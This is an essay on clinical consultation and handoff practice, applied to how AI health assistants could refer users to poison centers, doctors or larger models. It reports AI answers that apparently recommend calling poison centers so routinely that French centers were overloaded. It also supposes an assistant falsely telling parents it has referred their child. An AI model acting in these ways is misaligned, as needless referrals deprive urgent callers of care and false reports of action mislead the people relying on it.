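In 1983 Lee Goldman and colleagues published ten rules for consultants that doctors still cite. The consultant should determine the question and its urgency, and examine the patient instead of trusting the referring doctor's account. The advice should be short and specific, with a plan in case things go wrong. *The Role of the Medical Consultant in 2018* (2018) lists the remaining rules as respecting the referring doctor's territory, teaching tactfully, making contact in person and following up.

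Goldman's first two rules are needed because doctors who ask for help don't always say what they want to know or how soon. Doctors interviewed for *Education Research*, a study of inappropriate consults, wanted a specific question and some initial investigation by the person asking. MDedge advises keeping the first presentation to two or three minutes and choosing facts to suit the listener. A hematologist always needs to know about earlier blood clots, for example, but may not need to hear about acid reflux.

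If a poison center refers the 15 kg child who drank 100 ml of acetaminophen syrup, its message to the hospital might contain the following.

| Part of the handoff | Example |
|---|---|
| The question | Does this child need acetylcysteine? |
| The urgency | Blood test due at 6 p.m., four hours after the dose |
| The facts | Up to 100 ml of syrup at 160 mg per 5 ml, once, at 2 p.m.; 213 mg/kg; no symptoms; parents say it was an accident |
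| What has happened so far | No treatment; parents are driving the child in |
| Who is responsible | The poison center until the child arrives, then the emergency doctor |

The last row is easy to forget because it contains no medicine. Roche, Johansson and colleagues (2022), in *Patient and Clinician Perceptions of Factors Relevant to Ideal Specialty Consultations*, interviewed 30 doctors and eight patients and relatives at a Boston hospital. They found that an ideal consult involves 11 separate exchanges of information, some of which mainly signal "whose court the ball is in". An exchange could fail because it never happened, left someone out or came at the wrong time, or because the information was incomplete, wrong or misunderstood. Most of the rules were unwritten. One doctor said that specialists were expected to see the patient within 24 hours, which a new colleague would have to learn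 from experience. The designers of an AI assistant would have to write such rules down.

The doctors also disagreed about who should work out the question. One specialist complained that requests with no definite question left specialists with nothing to do. A hospitalist, a doctor who looks after patients in hospital, replied in effect that people who need help often don't know what they are missing, and that the consultant should help them find out. The hospitalist's argument is the better one to apply to an AI assistant. An assistant that waits until it can ask a good question will fail to refer the cases it understands least. Even without a good question, it can say what seems wrong and what it can't work out.

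Responsibility has become harder to assign since Goldman wrote. *Principles of effective consultation* (2007) updated the rules with a survey of 323 physicians from several specialties. Pallimed's *10 Commandments of Consultation* (2007) reports that surgeons, especially orthopedic surgeons, were much more likely than internists and family doctors to want co-management, in which the consultant shares responsibility for the patient. More than half of surgical patients now have a medical consult or co-management. Co-management can work well, but a surgeon may leave the patient to the internist once the operation is over. Two doctors can each believe that the other is in charge, and a chatbot's user and a busy clinic could surely make the same mistake.

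### The I-PASS trials

The best-studied format for handoffs is I-PASS, which hospitals developed for doctors going off shift. The letters stand for:

- **Illness severity:** how sick the patient is.
- **Patient summary:** what has happened and what the plan is.
- **Action list:** what the next doctor has to do.
- **Situation awareness and contingency plans:** what might go wrong, and what to do if it does.
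- **Synthesis by receiver:** the next doctor repeats the main points back.

The I-PASS handoff checklist has no place for a specific question, because a doctor who takes over a ward takes over all of its patients' care. A referral needs the information in the checklist and also the question the referring doctor wants the specialist to answer.

The main trial, *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), covered nine pediatric training programs in the United States and Canada. Researchers counted medical errors at each for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, and then counted again over the same months a year later. The trainee doctors had workshops and role-play, and senior doctors watched their handoffs and gave feedback.

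Across 10,740 admissions, errors fell 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Errors that harmed a patient fell 30 percent, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. The spoken handoff took barely longer, at 2.5 minutes per patient instead of 2.4.

The trial had no control group, so the hospitals may have improved for other reasons. But the rate of unpreventable harm barely changed, from 3.0 to 2.8 events per 100 admissions, which suggests that the patients hadn't become easier to treat. The physicians who classified the incidents also didn't know which period each incident came from, although the nurses who collected them did.

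Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six, and two hospitals accounted for nearly two thirds of the overall drop. Diagnostic errors fell by more than a third, while medication errors, the largest group, hardly changed. This makes some sense, since the next doctor learns what to suspect from a good handoff but can still make dosing mistakes, such as misplacing a decimal point.

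Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, repeated the exercise in 32 hospitals, most of which treated adults. After the program was introduced, the share of handoffs in which doctors usually included all five parts rose from 20 to 66 percent for spoken handoffs and from 10 to 74 percent for written ones. Harms from bad handoffs fell by 47 percent, with major ones falling from 1.7 to 0.9 a year for each trainee doctor.

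That second result is weaker evidence than the first trial's, because the trainees reported the harms themselves and knew about the program. The hospitals had also applied to take part. Several of the researchers hold equity in a company that provides I-PASS training, though statisticians with no connection to the company analyzed the data.

In smaller studies, a set format improved handoffs, but results differed on its further effects. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found better handoffs for 18 months but no significant change in outcomes such as readmissions. In *Implementation of a PEWS-integrated electronic SBAR handover model for pediatric inpatients*, nurses used an electronic form with a different format. Handover errors fell from 18 to 7 percent, and the time to write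 the report fell from about four and a half minutes to two. The comparison group came from an earlier period, so other changes may have contributed.

Most of the work in these programs went into getting busy people to use the format every time. Software can use it every time without reminders, but it can't complete the last step alone, because whoever receives the case has to repeat it back.

### When the account is wrong

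A format can ensure that every section is filled in, but not that the information is true. In *Prospective comparison of curbside versus formal consultations* (2013), doctors at Denver Health, a public hospital, measured how often an informal account is wrong.

When a colleague asked a hospitalist for informal advice, the hospitalist could ask questions but couldn't look at the patient's records. The hospitalist gave advice as usual and then asked permission for a formal consult. A second hospitalist, who knew only the patient's identity and the question, examined the patient and read the records within a few hours. The two then compared what they had learned and recommended.

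They did this for 47 patients. The informal account was wrong or incomplete for 24 of them (51 percent), and the formal consult changed the care of 28 (60 percent).

Two doctors can disagree even when they have the same facts, so not all of those changes came from bad information. The second doctor's advice differed in 7 of 23 cases when the informal account was accurate and complete, compared with 19 of 24 when it was faulty. All ten major changes in care followed a faulty account. The study was small and came from one hospital, whose patients may have been unusually complicated, but these limitations don't easily explain so large a gap.

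A colleague asked a consultant when to repeat a chest X-ray for a patient with low oxygen. The consultant saw the patient, found sepsis with a drug-resistant organism, and changed the antibiotics. A specific question is useful, but it can direct attention to the wrong problem, and a consultant who answers only that question will sometimes answer it well but miss what is making the patient ill.

The researchers found no way to predict which accounts would be faulty. Senior doctors' accounts were no more reliable than trainees', and asking more questions didn't noticeably help. The hospitalists had asked at least three questions in 39 of the 47 cases.

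An assistant that forwards only what a user typed is asking for a curbside consult based on a weaker account of the case. The Denver accounts came mostly from doctors, who had seen the patient and knew roughly what a colleague would want to know. Chatbot users often leave out important facts, as they did in the Oxford trial. The assistant should ask for those facts before it refers, unless the case is too urgent to wait, but the Denver results suggest that questions alone won't make the account reliable.

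The assistant can at least point out what information is missing. A summary that lists only the symptoms a patient has leaves out both "no vomiting" and "nobody asked about vomiting", which mean very different things. A good summary would separate what the user said, what the assistant concluded from it and what remains unknown. It should include the user's own words, in case the assistant misread them, and a way for the second tier to contact the user. Goldman's advice to look for yourself applies especially when the first tier has never seen the patient.

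### "The model defers to you"

Some AI tools hand a case to a doctor by withholding their prediction. Researchers usually evaluate these tools by assuming that the doctor will then decide as if the AI weren't there. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine American states.

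The clinicians treated written cases based on 45 real hospital patients who had trouble breathing. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none. Each disease has its own treatment, so the clinicians made three treatment decisions per patient.

Each clinician did three cases without AI, then six with an AI tool that scored the likelihood of each disease from 0 to 100. Three of the six included at least one prediction that was likely to be wrong. A randomly chosen group of 125 clinicians saw all the predictions. For the other 134, the tool replaced the predictions likely to be wrong with the message "the model defers to you" and showed the rest.

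The table covers only decisions where the tool made a bad prediction. A missed treatment is one the patient needed but the clinician didn't give.

| What the clinician saw | Correct decisions | Missed treatments | Needless treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The bad prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the bad predictions eliminated the extra needless treatments, but clinicians who saw the message still missed about as many treatments as those who saw the bad predictions. The difference between 62 and 55 percent accuracy could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

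Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient didn't have the disease. Everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that a deferral didn't indicate whether the disease was present, but people can confirm this and still feel reassured. The other possibility is availability bias, the tendency to give more weight to whatever comes to mind easily. Suppose the tool gives pneumonia a score of 90 and defers on heart failure. The clinician thinks about pneumonia, prescribes antibiotics and never considers heart failure.

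Physicians' longer training didn't protect them. Their missed treatments rose by 11 percentage points, compared with 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Experience with AI may have helped, since missed treatments rose by 2 points among the 78 clinicians who had used such a tool at work and by 13 among the rest. But the experienced group was also older and included more men and more physicians, and the study wasn't large enough to compare the groups properly.

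The researchers gave the AI an advantage by using the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. Only about 11 percent of the withheld predictions were correct. A real tool has to guess which of its predictions are wrong, so it would show some wrong ones and probably withhold more correct ones. On the other hand, the clinicians were filling in an online survey and might be more careful with a patient in front of them. They also always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness may have affected their later answers.

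The theory of deferral compares the model's accuracy with the expert's. These results suggest measuring the expert's accuracy after a deferral instead of using their accuracy on cases they handled alone. The deferral message also needs improvement. "Heart failure was not assessed. Please check for it" might work better than "the model defers to you" because it gives the clinician a task, and this would be easy to test.

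### Passing on the reasoning

When a system defers in this way, it hands the doctor the case without any guidance. In *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023) point out that experts get too much help when such a system answers, and may anchor on its decision, but get none when it defers. They propose that the machine write guidance on every case and leave every decision to the expert. Their early results on a medical diagnosis task were promising.

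In *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, Strong, Men and Noble (2024) describe "guided deferral", in which a language model reads clinical text and classifies the patient's disorder. The model still handles routine cases itself, but when it defers a case, it also sends the human its guidance. They designed the system around open models that a hospital could run on modest computers.

A consultant would expect this much from a colleague. "I think it's her heart, but the X-ray doesn't fit" is a more useful request than "please see this patient". It is also more dangerous if the colleague is wrong, because it can mislead the consultant, as bad predictions misled the clinicians who saw them. A model defers the cases where its reasoning is most likely to be faulty, so anchoring on that reasoning is a particular risk.

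A sensible compromise is to put the facts first, then the reason for the deferral, and then the model's tentative opinion with the evidence against it. The doctor will then have begun to form a view before reading the model's. A hospital could run an experiment like the one on the 259 clinicians to test whether this is enough to prevent anchoring.

### An AI that takes the history and leaves the advice

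Google has tried a more ambitious arrangement, in which the AI interviews every patient and a doctor makes every decision. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe a system called g-AMIE, short for guardrailed Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer. It works as follows:

1. The AI asks the patient about the problem and their medical history by text.
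2. It draws up a list of possible diagnoses, which the patient doesn't see, and asks further questions to choose between them.
3. It summarizes what it has learned, and the patient can correct it.
4. Throughout, a second program checks each message for individual medical advice before the patient sees it, and rewrites the message if necessary.
5. The AI writes a note with four parts: what the patient reported, any measurements or test results, the likely diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
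6. A primary care doctor reads the note beside the full transcript, edits it, and either sends the message or arranges to speak to the patient.

The doctor remains accountable and can do the review at any time, since the patient has left the conversation.

The researchers tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, 20 early-career primary care doctors and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the AI's job under the same rules. The reviewing doctors didn't know who had done the interview.

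| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview gave no individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Reviewing doctor sent the message, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68% | 43% | 35% |

These figures are impressive for a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model. But doctors don't normally interview patients by text without saying what they think, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates them. Google also built the system it was testing.

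The AI's interviews were better than the clinicians' but far from complete. Each scenario listed ten warning signs to ask about. The AI covered 64 percent of them, compared with 40 and 52 percent for the two human groups. The reviewing doctor therefore often got a tidy, readable note that left out about a third of the warning signs.

The review didn't reliably catch problems either. Independent physicians judged that the reviewing doctor's edits improved the AI's diagnoses in about 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. They approved of the reviewing doctor's decision in only half of the AI's cases, and when they disapproved, it was usually because of how the doctor had edited the note. Some common edits only shortened the note, for example by deleting the argument for the diagnosis. A doctor's sign-off settles who is responsible, but it adds less safety than one might hope.

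Reviewing a case took the doctor about 40 percent less time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. The AI would have saved more time if it had handled easy cases by itself.

The arrangement is least suitable for emergencies. One of the AI's notes didn't mention that the patient might need to go into hospital, and adding an escalation was a common edit for all three groups. If the doctor doesn't read the note until the next morning, that edit may come too late. The guardrails could make this worse because they count referrals as individual advice. An AI that followed them strictly couldn't tell a patient with signs of meningitis to go to an emergency department immediately. A system like this needs overrides like the poison centers', which should interrupt the interview and take precedence over the ban on advice.

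### What to tell the person you are referring

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health have no doctor waiting to read its notes, so they have to take the case to the next level of care themselves. The assistant therefore has to write for both the user, who must decide to seek care, and whoever sees them when they arrive.

Hospitals often neglect the first of these. Roche and colleagues heard that patients commonly learned about a consult when an unfamiliar specialist walked in, sometimes with a diagnosis that nobody had mentioned. Ideally, the patient hears beforehand why the team wants a specialist, what the visit will involve and when to expect it.

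Specific instructions also seem to be easier to follow. The Hospitalist describes a study in which doctors carried out 64 percent of consultants' recommendations when the recommendations specified neither the dose nor the duration of a treatment, 85 percent when they specified one, and all of them when they specified both. In another study, compliance rose from 79 to 96 percent when the consultant made no more than five recommendations, though shorter lists may come from simpler cases. The readers in these studies were doctors, but a frightened parent presumably needs clear instructions at least as much.

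For the child who drank 100 ml of syrup, an assistant could write something like this:

> Take Sam to the emergency department and aim to arrive by 5:30 p.m. He may have drunk more acetaminophen than is safe for his weight, and the hospital needs to test his blood at 6. If he needs the antidote, it works very well when given early. Bring the bottle. If he keeps vomiting, leave now. If he is hard to wake, call an ambulance. The hospital doesn't know you are coming, so show the staff this: 15 kg, up to 100 ml of acetaminophen syrup at 160 mg per 5 ml, once, at 2 p.m., by accident, no symptoms at 2:40 p.m.

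The message includes a place, a time, a reason and what would change the plan. The last sentence is for the nurse, and it also makes clear that nobody at the hospital has taken on the case yet. If an assistant writes "I've referred you to the emergency department" when it has contacted no one, the parents may think someone will call.

The assistant could then use the last step of I-PASS and ask the parents what they are going to do and when they will leave. If a parent answers "we'll see how he is in the morning", that reveals a misunderstanding the assistant can still correct.

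### A phone number or a warm transfer

The simplest way to refer someone to a telephone service is to give them the number, but then they have to call, wait for an answer and tell the whole story again. In a warm transfer, the first tier makes the call, waits for the second tier to answer, and explains the case while the user listens. It leaves only after checking that the other person has understood.

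The pregnant woman in New Jersey needed only a phone number, and she reached the poison center within minutes. The center's line is always open and its specialists take their own history from every caller, so a summary from the chatbot would have helped her little. A warm transfer helps more when the user is likely to put off the call, is too ill or upset to repeat the facts, or when the call might go unanswered. Someone who has just described a plan for suicide may well not call the number on a banner, even when one appears.

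The argument for warm transfers draws on what is known about hospital handoffs. The second tier gets the facts directly, as Goldman's rule about personal contact recommends, and can repeat them back. The user can correct any mistakes on the spot. The first tier also finds out at once whether anybody answered, which it can't do if it only gives the user a phone number.

A nurse who stays on the line keeps other callers waiting, but an AI assistant can do it with almost no delay to other users, so it has much less reason to leave early. The harder problem is that the receiving service has to be willing to take calls from software, including some needless ones. The assistant should also get the user's consent before passing on anything about their health. Some people will call a crisis line only if they can stay anonymous, and the assistant should still give them the number.

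When poison centers send a patient to hospital, they notify the hospital in advance. An assistant with permission and a working connection could do the same. Without a connection, it can give the user a phone number and a short summary to read aloud.

However it makes the transfer, the assistant should remain responsible for the case until a person accepts it. If no one answers the clinic's phone at two in the morning, the assistant should try the next service on its list and tell the user what to watch for in the meantime.

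## Who receives the referral, and how many they can take

An AI assistant can refer thousands of people to a poison center in the time a specialist there takes to answer one call. Each call is free for the caller and takes the specialist only a few minutes, but in France in 2026 there were too many calls for the specialists to answer.

### The overload in France

AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results, reached France on 23 July 2026. Since that summer, the country's eight poison centers have struggled to answer the phone. Agence France-Presse (AFP) reported this in November, in an article that Noovo Info published as *«Manger du moisi, c’est grave?»* (2026), or "Is it bad to eat mold?"

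In July and August, calls rose by 22 percent in Toulouse, 33 percent in Lyon, 51 percent in Bordeaux and 78 percent in Marseille, where the increase later reached 140 percent. Some callers asked whether they could eat a yogurt a day past its date, or a salad that had had a slug in it. Jérôme Langrand, who runs the Paris center, says that at least half of callers mention having consulted Google, ChatGPT or something similar. Some apologize for calling about something that seems trivial, but explain that the AI frightened them and gave them the number.

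The Paris center normally handles about 40,000 poisonings a year. It has brought in pharmacy and medical students to help, but two doctors have already quit. In Marseille, about 40 calls an hour come in between 6:30 and 10 p.m., and a single clinician covers the night.

Marseille also has only one phone line, so an emergency doctor whose comatose patient needs an antidote has to wait with everyone else. Katharina von Fabeck, the center's director, warns that the delay could have serious consequences for such patients, though the article doesn't report that it has harmed anyone.

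Langrand dates the surge to the day Google launched the summaries. *Google AI Overviews Roll Out in France* (Gabe, 2026), a search consultant's study of website traffic, also puts the launch in July. The timing and what callers tell the staff are good evidence that AI answers caused many of the calls. They are weaker evidence of how many, because some of these people would have searched the web and called anyway, and some poisonings are more common in summer. The summaries alone also can't explain why calls rose more than three times as much in Marseille as in Toulouse. The centers keep a coded record of every call, so they could learn a lot by comparing the share of harmless exposures before and after 23 July.

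Belgium's poison center was already getting calls like these in 2025. Centre Antipoisons' *Rapport Annuel 2025* (2026) describes some referrals from AI platforms as very apt and others as involving no risk of poisoning. Some callers had read an AI's answer and wanted an expert to confirm it. Calls about exposures rose only 1.33 percent that year, so referrals from AI don't have to overwhelm a center. Nobody has explained why France fared so much worse.

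The Belgian center tries to keep its line free by answering simple questions on its website, which had 944,000 visitors in 2025. People contacted the center itself 64,775 times. The French centers are considering adding to their own sites, though AFP reports that it is too early to tell whether recent changes to the Belgian site have worked. They also want AI companies to stop recommending the call so routinely. Letters to Google, Mistral AI and the makers of ChatGPT and Claude had received no reply by late November. In October the centers' association asked the health ministry for 2 million euros a year, and the ministry says it is studying solutions.

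Another option is a recorded message asking callers without symptoms to ring back during office hours. This seems the riskiest option, because a child who has just drunk 100 ml of acetaminophen syrup has no symptoms, and the antidote may work less well by the time the office opens.

### Why the wait grows faster than the calls

Suppose one specialist answers a line and calls take six minutes on average, so the line can handle ten an hour. Calls arrive at random but at a steady average rate. Their lengths also vary at random, with many short calls and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). The specialist takes callers in order and nobody hangs up. If λ calls arrive per hour, the average wait in hours is

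λ / (10 × (10 − λ)).

| Calls per hour | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6 minutes |
| 6 | 9 minutes |
| 8 | 24 minutes |
| 9 | 54 minutes |
| 9.5 | 1 hour 54 minutes |
| 12 | Keeps growing, as the line falls two callers further behind every hour |

A specialist who gets five calls an hour is free half the time and can catch up after a busy spell. At nine calls an hour, the specialist is free only a tenth of the time, and the backlog from one busy spell is often still there when the next one starts.

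Going from 5 calls an hour to 9 is an 80 percent rise, close to what Marseille had in the summer, and it makes the wait nine times as long. A much smaller rise can add more to the wait if the line is already busy. A 22 percent increase, as in Toulouse, would take a line from 5 calls an hour to 6.1 and add about three minutes to the wait. The same increase would take a line from 8 calls an hour to 9.76 and lengthen the wait from 24 minutes to about four hours.

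Real callers give up long before that. Some then go to an emergency department, and others, including a few who are in danger, do nothing. Real centers also have more than one person answering at busy times, which makes waiting times less sensitive to call volume, but waits still rise steeply as a center nears its limit.

A needless referral does more harm when the specialist line is busy. At five calls an hour, each extra call adds about 12 minutes to the other callers' total wait. At nine calls an hour, it adds about nine hours. An assistant that counts a needless call only as six minutes of a specialist's time leaves out nearly all of the harm on the busier line.

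Adding staff is very effective for the same reason. On the line that gets nine calls an hour, a second specialist would cut the average wait from 54 minutes to about a minute and a half. That is a strong argument for giving the French centers the money, at least until someone fixes the AI answers.

Letting hospital doctors go first would also help the sickest patients immediately. If one of the nine calls each hour comes from a hospital and moves to the front of the queue, that doctor would wait about six minutes instead of 54, and everyone else would wait about 60. It is hard to justify making a comatose patient wait behind a caller with a minor question, and a separate number for hospitals would make the change easy to arrange.

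### Two online tools in front of the same line

An online tool can handle some of these calls, but how many depends on its design. In the test by Chary and colleagues, webPOISONCONTROL referred 36 percent of the low-risk cases to the poison center, and PoisonHelp referred 83 percent.

Neither tool is a chatbot. *AI Medical Diagnosis*, a PoisonHelp page from America's Poison Centers, explains that experts write and update the tool's recommendations and warns people not to rely on ChatGPT in a poisoning.

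Users of webPOISONCONTROL enter the patient's symptoms as well as the dose, and the tool sorts the symptoms into expected, minor and serious. Users can also scan a barcode or enter the imprint on a pill. The tool follows up later and changes its advice if new symptoms appear. PoisonHelp users enter whether the patient has symptoms, but not which ones. They can also chat with a specialist.

Suppose ten families an hour have a low-risk question, and the line has one specialist, as before. If they all called directly, the specialist could never clear the queue. If they all tried PoisonHelp first, about 8.3 an hour would still have to call, and they would wait 29 minutes on average. With webPOISONCONTROL, about 3.6 would have to call, and they would wait about three minutes. This assumes that the tools attract only people who would have called anyway, so it may overstate how much both tools help.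 If AI Overviews recommend calling as routinely as the French centers say, they filter out an even smaller share of calls than PoisonHelp does.

webPOISONCONTROL and the staff rarely disagreed about emergency care. In nine cases, the staff kept the person at home but webPOISONCONTROL sent them to an emergency department. Five had taken a double dose, and two were adults who had swallowed opioids with no naloxone, the antidote, at hand. Another had a caustic substance in the eye, and the last had swallowed a trace of something with no known safe dose. A cautious specialist could have made the same choice as webPOISONCONTROL in most of these cases.

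PoisonHelp recommended home care for only one person whom the staff had sent to hospital, a toddler who had swallowed an object. An X-ray showed the object in the child's lower abdomen, and the hospital sent the child home. But 800 low-risk cases are too few to show that either tool would catch a rare disaster.

### Electronic consults

Patients can wait weeks or months to see a hospital specialist. One way to shorten the wait is the electronic consult, or e-consult. A family doctor sends a written question through a shared computer system, usually with access to the patient's records. The specialist either answers in writing or asks to see the patient.

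Los Angeles County introduced e-consults in its public clinics. Michael Barnett and colleagues (2017), in *Los Angeles Safety-Net Program eConsult System Was Rapidly Adopted and Decreased Wait Times to See Specialists*, report that doctors were sending about 12,000 e-consults a month by 2015. The median reply took one day, and specialists resolved a quarter of the questions without a visit. Three to four years after the system started, patients who needed an appointment were getting one sooner than before.

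The number of specialist visits stayed about the same, even though a quarter of the questions no longer led to a visit, because a clinic with a long waiting list is always full. When some people come off the list, the others are seen earlier. Other changes over those years may also have contributed to the shorter waits.

An e-consult has some of the weaknesses of a curbside consult, because the specialist never sees the patient. But the specialist can read the records, unlike the hospitalists in Denver, and can answer several questions between appointments without both doctors having to be free at the same time.

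An AI assistant could use a service like this for questions that can wait, such as whether a slowly changing rash needs a dermatologist. It could ask the user for the missing facts, write the question and attach a photograph. However, someone has to carry out the specialist's advice. In Los Angeles the patient's own doctor did this, but many people who ask a chatbot don't have a doctor. A reply the next day would also come too late for a parent who needs to know tonight whether to drive to the hospital.

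### A stronger model as the second tier

If a question is merely too hard, a small model can pass it to a larger one. The larger model costs more to run, but it can run at any hour and answer many people at once.

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) copies a hospital's hierarchy. Language models play the parts of nurse, physician and specialist, and more complex cases go to higher tiers. The system did better than other arrangements of models on four of five tests of healthcare safety, by up to 8.2 percent. Removing the lowest tier hurt performance the most, and the system worked better with more advanced models in the early tiers. A first tier that doesn't recognize a danger may never pass the case on, so there is a good argument for putting a strong model there if you can afford it, even though hospitals usually put their most experienced people at the top.

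Most systems of this kind choose a model before it starts to answer, or judge the answer once it is finished. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, instead lets a small model hand over partway through:

1. The small model starts writing its answer.
2. At each step, the system records a sign of uncertainty, such as how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the possible next words.
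3. A formula turns all the signs so far into a probability that the finished answer will be right. The system has learned this formula from earlier answers that somebody marked right or wrong.
4. If the probability is below a threshold, the small model stops. The larger model receives the question and a summary of the work so far.
5. Otherwise the small model continues. If it gets to the end without handing over, the user sees its answer.

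The threshold comes from comparing two costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs 100, calling the larger model costs 10, and the small model would need r more to finish. Let p be the small model's chance of being right and q the larger model's. Handing over costs 10 + 100(1 − q) and finishing costs r + 100(1 − p), so handing over is better when

p < q − 0.10 + r/100.

If the larger model is right 90 percent of the time and writing the whole answer costs 10, the threshold is 90 percent at the start and falls to 80 percent by the end. It starts higher because handing over early saves the cost of writing the rest.

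The small model can write a little more before deciding whether to hand over, which helps if the next few words will show whether it is on the right track. The simple rule ignores this option and assumes that the model must either hand over now or finish alone. The best rule therefore waits longer before handing over. Shaikh proves that it still consists of a threshold at each step, which a computer can calculate by working backwards from the end of the answer.

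Shaikh tried the method on programming tasks with the 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. At the same cost, handing over partway through an answer worked better than judging finished answers. The estimated probability of success also became more informative as the answer went on. Shaikh had registered both predictions in advance, along with a third that the experiment did not confirm. Both models are small and old, and the test used one fixed threshold instead of recalculating it at each step.

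The main danger is a model that is confident but wrong. Suppose the formula gives a 95 percent chance of success near the end of an answer, but the true chance is 50 percent. The expected loss appears to be 5 for finishing and 20 for handing over, so the model finishes, though the true expected loss is 50. Adjusting the threshold would hardly help, because any threshold strict enough to stop this answer would stop almost everything. Shaikh concludes that designers should improve calibration before looking for a cleverer rule. More marked answers help, but it takes four times as many to halve the guaranteed limit on the extra loss.

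### Whether models miss the same things

Shaikh's formula assumes, probably wrongly, that the larger model is as accurate on the questions the small model often gets wrong as on any others. Suppose the larger model is right 90 percent of the time overall but only 60 percent of the time on those questions. The threshold at the end of the answer then falls from 80 to 50 percent. A small model with a 55 percent chance of being right should keep the question, because the larger model is only slightly more likely to be right and costs more.

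There is good evidence that models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors. So did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had made them, which makes it harder to get an independent second opinion from the best models available.

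But models don't always miss the same cases. In MedSafe-Dx, Claude Opus 5.5 missed only cases of cluster headache and sarcoidosis, while all but two of GPT-6.1 Sol's misses were pancreatic cancer, so they had at most two misses in common. If a warning from either model had been enough to escalate a case, the pair would have missed at most two of the 640 serious cases, but they would also have escalated between 29 and 57 percent of the benign ones. Human doctors might then have had many more patients to see.

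This works only if both models assess every patient. If Opus 5.5 had been the first tier, it would not have referred the patients with cluster headache, so a second tier that was excellent at recognizing the condition would never have received their cases.

Two models that read the same conversation lack the same facts. If a parent doesn't mention that the child took a second medicine, neither the first-tier model nor a larger one has that information. The larger model may be better at asking for it, but the first-tier model should already have asked.

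### Deferring less when the experts are busy

In the usual form of learning to defer, the penalty for asking an expert doesn't depend on how many people are already waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) takes the queue into account. For each question, its system compares the expected penalty for a wrong AI answer with the penalty for asking the expert, which includes the extra waiting that one more question will cause.

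Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 100 points and the expert's time as a loss of 10. If nobody is waiting and nobody is likely to be, deferring loses 10 points, so the system should defer unless the AI has at least a 90 percent chance of being right. If the queue is long and another question would add a loss of 30 points in waiting, deferring loses 40 points and the threshold falls to 60 percent. An answer with a 75 percent chance of being right would therefore go to an expert in the first case and straight to the user in the second.

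The system also has to learn how reliable the AI is. It can estimate confidence by putting the same question to the model several times and counting how many answers agree, but it starts without data on how often a given level of agreement means a right answer. It gets that data only when an expert answers a deferred question, so each data point adds a question to the experts' queue.

Saketos and colleagues deal with this by using a deliberately pessimistic estimate of accuracy. For each level of confidence, their algorithm records the answers that experts have checked, takes the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with that record, and defers if this is below the threshold for the current queue. In a run of 50,000 questions, three right answers out of three would count as an accuracy of only about 1 percent, and 100 out of 100 as about 88 percent.

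If an algorithm gets three answers right by luck at some level of confidence, and treats them as proof that it is reliable there, it could stop deferring at that level. Experts would then no longer check those answers, so the algorithm would never get the feedback needed to correct the mistake.

The researchers tested the method on 50,000 medical exam questions with a small model, Qwen3-4B. Accounting for the queue made no difference when experts finished each question before the next one arrived, but it was essential for keeping costs down when they were slower. The researchers also proved that the extra cost of learning grows, at worst, roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions would about double it. No other method could do much better in the worst case.

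Experts' time is also scarce while designers are training a system. The standard approach asks every expert about every training case, so three experts and 10,000 cases require 30,000 opinions. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that asks at most one expert per case. The algorithm keeps a set of possible referral rules and discards those that do clearly worse than the best. For each new case it picks an expert at random, and it is more likely to ask for that expert's opinion if the remaining rules differ on whether to refer the case to that expert. It matched the accuracy of the standard approach with less than 40 percent as many opinions. However, the method needs training cases with known right answers, and it doesn't limit how often the finished system calls on the experts.

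A poison center couldn't use the queue-based algorithm as it stands. It treats experts as always right and all errors as equally bad. It uses only the AI's confidence, not the content of the question, so it would handle a question about a coma the same way as one about old yogurt if the AI were equally confident about both. When the queue is full, it shows the user the AI's answer, however unreliable.

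The idea is still good for mild cases. If the line in Marseille is overloaded at 8 p.m., an assistant that is fairly sure the yogurt is harmless should say so and leave out the phone number. The overrides shouldn't depend on the queue. A person who has taken a dangerous dose, or who may have taken it on purpose, needs a referral however busy the line is, and if nobody at the poison center can answer, the assistant should send them to an emergency department.

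To take the wait into account when it refers people, an assistant needs the current length of the queue. A poison center could publish its wait in machine-readable form, much as some hospitals post the waits in their emergency departments. The center should also count the people whom assistants advise to stay home only because the line is busy. Otherwise the queue will look short, and a ministry deciding whether to pay for more staff may conclude that the center has enough.

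## Follow-up, records and checks on the first tier

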